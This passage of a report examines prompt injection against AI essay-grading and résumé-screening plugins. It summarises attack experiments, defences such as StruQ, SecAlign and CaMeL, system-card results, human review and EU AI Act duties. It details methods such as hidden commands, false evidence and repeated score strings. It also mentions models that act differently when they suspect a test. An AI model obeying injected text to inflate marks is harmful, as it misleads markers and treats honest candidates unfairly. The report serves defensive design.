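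| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |

Across all three tasks, Gros and Gleave made 60 comparisons between layouts with and without the pretend tool. The tool made attacks clearly more successful in 29 of them, clearly less successful in one, and made no clear difference in the other 30. The standard advice to put instructions in a system message didn't help much on the maths task either. Attack success rates were slightly or moderately higher with that layout for six of the seven models, but they varied so much between runs that some of these differences may be due to chance.

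Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn to trust tools during training, when a calculator or search engine is usually right and often the best source of facts available. Many of the successful injections included a claim that someone had already checked the answer, which may be more convincing when it seems to come from a tool. A model that doesn't follow instructions in tool output can still believe the claims in it.

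This may also explain why earlier results looked better. In Kaya and colleagues' shop chatbot, the tool role was the safest place for a customer review, but their attacker wanted the chatbot to do something unrelated to the customer's question. Gros and Gleave also cite a small test from the paper on SecAlign, a training method. In that test, GPT-4o mini followed only 1% of simple commands in the output of a dummy tool. Neither test asked a model to judge the text that contained the injection, as a scoring plugin does.

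Adding a warning clearly helped in 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in 3. With GPT-5.4, the warning almost eliminated successful attacks when the answer was in a user message but had no effect when the answer was in tool output.

Most of the models answered without extended reasoning by default. When the researchers replayed the attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with a medium reasoning setting, the success rate for tool output fell from 97% to 27%. They had developed those attacks against the model without reasoning, so attacks developed against the reasoning setting might succeed more often.

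The task also mattered. When models chose between two answers, attacks usually succeeded less than 10% of the time. The attacker didn't know whether its text would appear first or second, so a command to prefer one position would be wrong half the time. When models gave 1-to-10 ratings, the software that read the scores recorded the first number in the expected format, so an attack could succeed by getting the model to repeat a 10 before giving its real rating. Reading the last number instead greatly reduced many of the success rates, though attacks still tended to work better through the pretend tool.

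### Training a model to separate instructions from data

An ordinary fence relies on the model respecting markers it may never have seen. Training can teach the model what the markers mean. StruQ reserves special tokens for the developer and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the developer's part of the prompt. SecAlign goes further by training the model to prefer answers that ignore an injected instruction over answers that follow it. Both methods need access to the model's parameters, so an operator who rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't apply them.

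Mu and colleagues developed a related method called FIDS and compared it with their one-sentence warning. They took 10,000 examples, none of them résumés, from a general collection of conversations. They inserted an unrelated instruction from one example into the text of another and trained a model to point out the inserted instruction. Most of these instructions were harmless, so the model had to learn to recognise text that didn't belong rather than text that looked malicious.

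The table shows how often four kinds of hidden text improved a candidate's verdict, and how many honest candidates the model accepted.

| | No defence | Warning | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to accept the candidate | 31% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Invented work experience | 41% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| Repeated keywords | 16% | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| False notice that the job requirements had changed | 81% | 81% | 55% | 41% |
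| **Average attack success** | **42%** | **32%** | **27%** | **16%** |
| **Honest candidates accepted** | **46%** | **34%** | **36%** | **27%** |

On average, the training gave more protection than the warning and caused slightly fewer honest candidates to lose their place. Its advantage came mostly from the false notices, which the warning did nothing to stop. Perhaps a notice about the job looked like a message from the employer rather than cheating by the candidate. The warning did better against invented experience and keywords. In grading, the closest equivalent to the false notice is a fake rubric.

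Using both defences cut the attacks' average success rate by more than half, but the model also accepted 42% fewer honest candidates. Some of the protection may simply come from strictness, since a model that rejects more people will also reject more cheats. If a university failed that share of the students who should have passed in order to stop a few injections, its marking would be worse overall.

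We can't tell how many of those rejections were mistakes, because Mu and colleagues measured them against the model's own earlier verdicts. Human verdicts didn't provide a firm standard either. Three annotators with hiring experience independently judged 61 pairs of jobs and candidates, and all three agreed on only 20.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most developers test a defence on a fixed collection of known injections, which can make it look more effective than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

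Programs refined the attacks by trial and error against each defended system. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while at least one participant succeeded in all of them.

All the main approaches failed to some degree. Two methods that mark or repeat the trusted parts of a prompt let through about 1% of attacks from a standard collection, but more than 95% of adapted attacks. The attack success rate against a later version of SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%, and StruQ failed in every case tested. PIGuard performed better than the other guard models, but attacks still got past it 71% of the time.

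These figures overstate the risk from an ordinary student. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and many attempts, and in the guard model tests the attacker could see how confident the guard was. A student usually submits an essay once and sees only a mark, which gives them little information for improving an attack. Nasr and colleagues also agree that guard models are useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the injections in the hireEZ résumés were unsophisticated.

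Some guard models are free to download, so a student could revise a text at home, without using the university's plugin, until the guard stopped flagging it. This wouldn't guarantee a higher mark, but it would remove one obstacle. Tests with fixed attacks show roughly how well a defence works against people who copy an old trick, but not how long it will last once someone has a reason to study it.

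Some developers now include adaptive attacks in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI built an automated attacker in 2025 to target the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker tries an injection in a simulator, receives the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection several times. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that worked. This training addresses the criticism of fixed tests, but it covers only the attacks OpenAI's attacker can find. The company says prompt injection may never be completely eliminated.

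### What recent system cards report

According to system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's safety tests, resistance to injection improved quickly between late 2025 and mid-2026. In November 2025, a single strong attack from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

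If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in any particular use of the model.

By July 2026, Gray Swan's test contained 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The table shows success rates after 15 attempts, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

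| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Single attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded only 0.2% of the time. The attacks may differ from those used in 2025, so the two sets of figures don't give an exact rate of progress. Other tests also suggest progress. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, the model that did badly with fake examples and on the maths task.

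These results are encouraging for scoring plugins, but they don't show how often text in an essay could raise its mark. Gray Swan's scenarios involve coding, using tools and operating a computer, and results from one setting may not hold in another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200.

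Some of the lowest attack success rates also depend on software around the model. In a test of 129 browser scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards and never with them. One safeguard scans incoming text for injections, and the other blocks dangerous actions. A plugin that calls the model directly may have neither. Blocking dangerous actions would do little to protect scores, because awarding 1 point instead of 0 is not a dangerous action.

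None of these figures cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models released in November 2026. Fable 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also makes test results in general harder to interpret.

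OpenAI's system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it may resist a staged attack in a benchmark but still accept a false line in an ordinary essay. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Jailbreaks come from the user rather than a document, so this doesn't show that resistance to injection declined too.

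## How can a plugin be designed to limit the damage when the model is fooled?

Designers can limit the damage by preventing a model from choosing any actions, such as opening other files or sending messages, after it has read an untrusted document. This protects data and tools even when an injection succeeds, but it does not protect the score, because a false score looks like any other score the plugin has to accept. Catching false scores requires other measures, such as checking the evidence, scoring the document more than once and having a person review the result.

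### Keeping the document away from decisions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that language models will remain vulnerable and considers what useful systems people can still build. Its main rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

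| Design | Why untrusted text can't choose an action | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads the text | The content of those actions, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate call with no tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about its own document |
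| Dual model | One model uses the tools and never sees the text, while another reads the text and has no tools | The answers of the model that reads it |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any model reads the text | The values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes a user's request before the model writes its reply | The first step, such as a database search |

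CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses the fifth design. Suppose a lecturer asks an assistant to mark an essay and email the marks to a second examiner. A system built like CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the lecturer's request, but not the essay. It writes a short program that fetches the essay, gets it marked and emails the marks.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the essay.
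3. The program passes the essay to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The software emails that answer to the address the lecturer gave.

If the essay contains an instruction to email the class list to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the program was complete before any model read the essay and has no step for sending that email. Willison explains that the program is written in a restricted language, which lets software label any value that comes from untrusted text and track it through every step. An operator could use these labels to stop the program from using text from an essay as an email address.

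Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reasoned about what an attacker could do in each of ten applications. They did not attack working systems, so their conclusions depend on developers building the separation correctly. They doubt that general-purpose assistants can offer reliable guarantees with current models. A scoring plugin is easier to protect because it has one narrow job and needs few or no actions.

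### Why a false mark still gets through

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that screens résumés. In the simplest version, one model reads all the résumés together, so a candidate can use their résumé to promote themselves or discredit rivals. In a safer version, a separate model call scores each résumé against fixed criteria, and the system returns the highest-scoring candidates. This prevents a résumé from affecting anyone else's score, but a malicious one can still raise its own ranking.

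They also consider ranking résumés by how similar their text is to the job requirements, so that the model never reads the raw résumés and can't follow commands in them. However, an applicant could still copy phrases from the job advertisement, and most of the hidden text in the hireEZ résumés was false evidence of this general kind rather than commands.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are fairly relaxed about this remaining risk because an attacker could get the same result without an injection. For example, a shop's customer who injects text to make a product look good could have written a glowing review instead. This argument is much weaker for essays, because the honest way to get a higher score is to write a better essay, which is the work a cheating student is trying to avoid.

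No check on the form of the answer can solve the problem, because the extra point for sources that the canal essay needs is as valid in form as the 0 it deserves. Someone or something has to read and judge the essay to tell which mark is right, and that is the task the model was fooled on.

### Rebuilding the essay plugin

Even so, the operator can make a false mark harder to get and easier to notice. The table shows how to rebuild the essay plugin in eight steps.

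| Step | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the file at the deadline and extract only the text that the page displays | Hidden commands, hidden evidence and later changes to the file | Visible commands and false claims |
| 2. Send one essay per call | One essay changing another's mark or exposing its text | An essay changing its own mark |
| 3. Give the model no tools, memory or other files | Data theft and harmful actions by the model | A false mark |
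| 4. Accept only five marks of 0, 1 or 2, with a short comment on each and a quotation for every 1 or 2 | Missing marks, a mark of 20 and unexpected fields | A 1 that should be a 0 |
| 5. Add up the marks in ordinary code | A false total | False marks within the total |
| 6. Check each quotation against the visible text | Evidence that the model invented or found in hidden text | Real quotations that don't justify the mark |
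| 7. Display comments as plain text, without links or images | Programs and image requests in the lecturer's browser | Misleading praise |
| 8. Store the exact input, prompt, model version and answer | Disputes that nobody can investigate | The false mark, until somebody looks |

Several of these steps are specific versions of general advice from Reyes, who changed a plugin's verdict with one hidden line. Reyes recommends checking the plugin's inputs and outputs, restricting its access to what it needs, and logging every interaction.

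**Visible text.** For step 1, software can draw each page as an image, read the words in the image, and discard any text in the file that doesn't appear there. It will sometimes drop legitimate text, such as a faint footnote. The plugin could show students the extracted text when they upload an essay so they can report anything missing. A dishonest student could also use this to check whether a hidden line had survived, but an operator may reasonably decide that protecting honest students from missing text matters more.

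Many model providers can enforce the fixed format in step 4 while the model is writing. The software blocks any token that would break the format, so the model can't return a 20 or replace the marks with an error message. If the provider doesn't offer this, the backend can check the finished answer and ask the model again if it is invalid. The format should also let the model refer a blank or unreadable file to a person, so it doesn't have to invent marks.

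**Quotations.** Software can check whether a quotation appears in the essay, but not whether it supports the mark. If a visible command makes the model give a 1 for sources, the model can quote any sentence from the essay and pass the check. The quotation still helps the lecturer, who can see that a sentence about warehouses is poor evidence of research. The software should ignore differences in spacing and line breaks. A failed match should lead to another marking or a human check, not a 0, because models sometimes misquote honest students' essays.

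Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar use of quotations in a tool that summarises product reviews. They warn that attackers can learn what kind of evidence the tool cites and write reviews to match, and that users may stop reading the evidence if checking it becomes tedious.

**Comments.** Even a plain-text comment can contain words the student chose. An operator could avoid this by adapting the context-minimisation design, so that a second model call writes the feedback from the five marks and the marking scheme, without the essay. The feedback couldn't then repeat injected text, but it would be much less useful because it couldn't mention anything the student had written.

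Three versions of the canal essay show which attacks the rebuilt plugin stops. In the first, the student hides a command to give 1 point for sources, and in the second, a list of books. Step 1 removes the hidden text in both cases, and the essay gets the 5 it deserves. In the third, the student adds the books to the visible bibliography without using them. The model quotes one entry and gives 1 point, the quotation passes the check, and the essay passes with a 6.

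The operator could close this gap by accepting only quotations from the body of the essay for that criterion. The student would then have to add false citations to the argument itself. This old form of cheating could also fool a hurried human marker, but a lecturer can check the citations by looking up the book.

### What the record should contain

Without the record in step 8, the lecturer may be unable to explain a mark, though the record does not prevent an attack. The plugin should store the original file, the text it sent to the model, the complete prompt with its message roles, the model's full answer, the score, and the versions of the model and the extraction software. An exact model version matters because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

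With this record, an investigator can search the input for the passage that caused a strange mark, or rerun the same input several times. *AI Prompt Injections*, advice to employers from the law firm Mintz, also recommends keeping records in case someone later challenges a hiring decision. The records will contain personal information, so the operator needs to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

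### Marking again without the suspect passage

If the software finds hidden text, the plugin can remove it and mark the visible essay. The lecturer can use this mark without knowing why the text was there, because the grade should depend only on what a reader can see. A separate inquiry can deal with the reason.

Marking both versions several times also helps show whether the passage changed the score. Suppose the essay gets 6, 6, 5, 6 and 6 with the passage, and 5, 5, 5, 6 and 5 without it. The averages are 5.8 and 5.2, which suggests that the passage raised the score, although five markings of each version are too few to rule out chance. If 2% of 1,000 essays need ten extra markings each, the plugin makes 200 extra calls, an increase of about 20%.

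The comparison is harder to interpret when the suspect passage is visible. Removing a genuine paragraph of evidence should also lower the mark, so a drop doesn't prove manipulation. A person has to decide whether the passage belongs in the essay. The method also can't help with a passage nobody has identified.

### Limiting repeated attempts

A student who can submit drafts and see the scores can try one injection after another, then reuse one that worked in the final version. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 40% after ten attempts and 79% after 30. Attempts are rarely independent, so the real chances are probably lower.

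Repeated marking can also reward students who don't inject any instructions. Suppose the pass mark is 6, and an essay that deserves a 5 gets a 6 20% of the time. If the plugin allows five submissions and keeps the best mark, the essay passes about 67% of the time. The operator can prevent this by counting only the final submission and saving its mark, so that resubmitting the same file doesn't produce a new mark.

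The operator could also give feedback on drafts without marks, but an attacker may learn more from written comments than from a mark, so a limit on drafts is still useful. It won't stop a student who tests injections on the same model at home, and a very low limit would deprive honest students of useful feedback. Two or three drafts with comments, followed by one marked submission, seems a sensible compromise for most courses.

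### How much does human review help?

Mintz calls meaningful human review "the single most important safeguard" and argues that it addresses both manipulation and bias. A person can notice things the model missed, but the evidence on how people use AI recommendations is not very encouraging.

In a study that the University of Washington announced in November 2025, 528 people recruited online chose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. For each job, they saw five résumés and picked three people to interview. Two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men were equally qualified. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was there to disguise the study's purpose.

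Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too. When the AI was severely biased and recommended candidates of only one race, participants followed its picks about 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations.

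This suggests that showing a reviewer the résumés along with a recommendation does not guarantee an independent decision. It also counts against the claim that human review deals with bias, at least when the reviewer sees the recommendation first. Kyra Wilson, who led the study, cited a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

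The study did not test prompt injection, so the 90% figure does not measure how many injected scores a reviewer would accept. The AI's picks were as well qualified as the alternatives, so participants could follow it without choosing a plainly weaker candidate. A recruiter might well object if an injection put an unqualified applicant first. The participants also weren't making real hiring decisions, and a professional who has to work with the new employee may be more careful.

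In other ways, an injected score may be harder to notice, because severe bias produces a visible pattern across several candidates, while an injection can change just one score. The study's equally qualified candidates most resemble essays near the pass mark, where a lecturer could reasonably accept either a 5 or a 6. The reviewer is probably least likely to correct the model on these essays, and a single point matters most for them.

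Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading requests they find annoying. They also cite research showing that experts often ignore useful advice from algorithms while laypeople rely on it too much. Requiring approval for every mark could therefore lead reviewers to approve many marks with little checking.

A lecturer with time to mark every essay before seeing the model's marks wouldn't need the plugin. It takes less time to do this only for the essays that the model gave exactly 6 and a random tenth of the others. A student who knew this might aim for a 7, but would still have a one-in-ten chance of a full review. The lecturer should also read some of the failed essays, since the plugin can wrongly fail honest students.

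### Flags and false accusations

The plugin should send flagged essays to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. When injections are rare, even a good detector can flag as many honest students as cheats. If it flagged 19 essays, automatic rejection would fail all 19 students, while a lecturer spending five minutes on each could check them in about an hour and a half.

The plugin should show the lecturer the flagged passage and its place in the file, because a label such as "prompt injection" alone could sound like a finding of guilt. White text may be left over from a template. A hidden command to raise the mark is much stronger evidence of cheating, but someone other than the student may have written it, so the lecturer should check the original upload and let the student explain before accusing anyone.

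Automatic rejection would also let anyone who could edit another person's document before submission, such as a member of the same project group, get it rejected by adding a hidden command. Marking only the visible text removes most of the incentive to do this, because the hidden command changes neither the mark nor the outcome.

A human check has drawbacks too. Mintz recommends tools that flag invisible text and unusual font colours, but a busy recruiter might treat a flag as an easy reason to discard an application. The operator should therefore record what the reviewer decided and why. If reviewers uphold nearly every flag without contacting the applicant, the check probably adds little.

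### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose, and many scoring plugins fall into its high-risk category. The European Commission's page of examples, *Education and vocational training*, lists as high-risk systems that grade tests, quizzes and exams that count towards a final evaluation. It also includes systems that only propose grades, so calling the marks suggestions would not exempt a plugin. A tool that calculates the average of existing grades can be exempt. Feedback that only the student uses, with no effect on grades, generally falls outside the high-risk category.

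In hiring, the AI Act covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications and evaluate candidates (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a tool that ranks applicants for recruiters. It counts as high-risk even though the recruiters can override it, because its scores are a main basis for their decisions. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, state as a general principle that human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status.

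The Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For a marking plugin, these would normally be the vendor and the university.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, protection must also cover inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but an essay with a hidden command seems to fit both descriptions. A vendor could argue that a student is authorised to submit essays, but that permission probably doesn't extend to setting the mark. The law requires protection appropriate to the risks, so one successful injection would not by itself prove a violation.

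**Human oversight.** Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, monitor it, and disregard or reverse its output. It must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause this bias. The University of Washington study concluded that awareness of bias in the AI itself was not enough to cancel its effect.

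The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 doesn't specify whether those logs must include the full prompt or the extracted text, so a university that wants to investigate injections should ask its vendor to store both. It may also want to keep the logs longer if students can appeal after six months.

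These duties for scoring systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

Systems on the market before the new date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation gives the 2030 date in a paragraph about older systems, although Cooley describes it as the deadline for public-authority systems in general. A public university that starts using a newly released grading plugin in 2028 should not assume it has until 2030 to comply.
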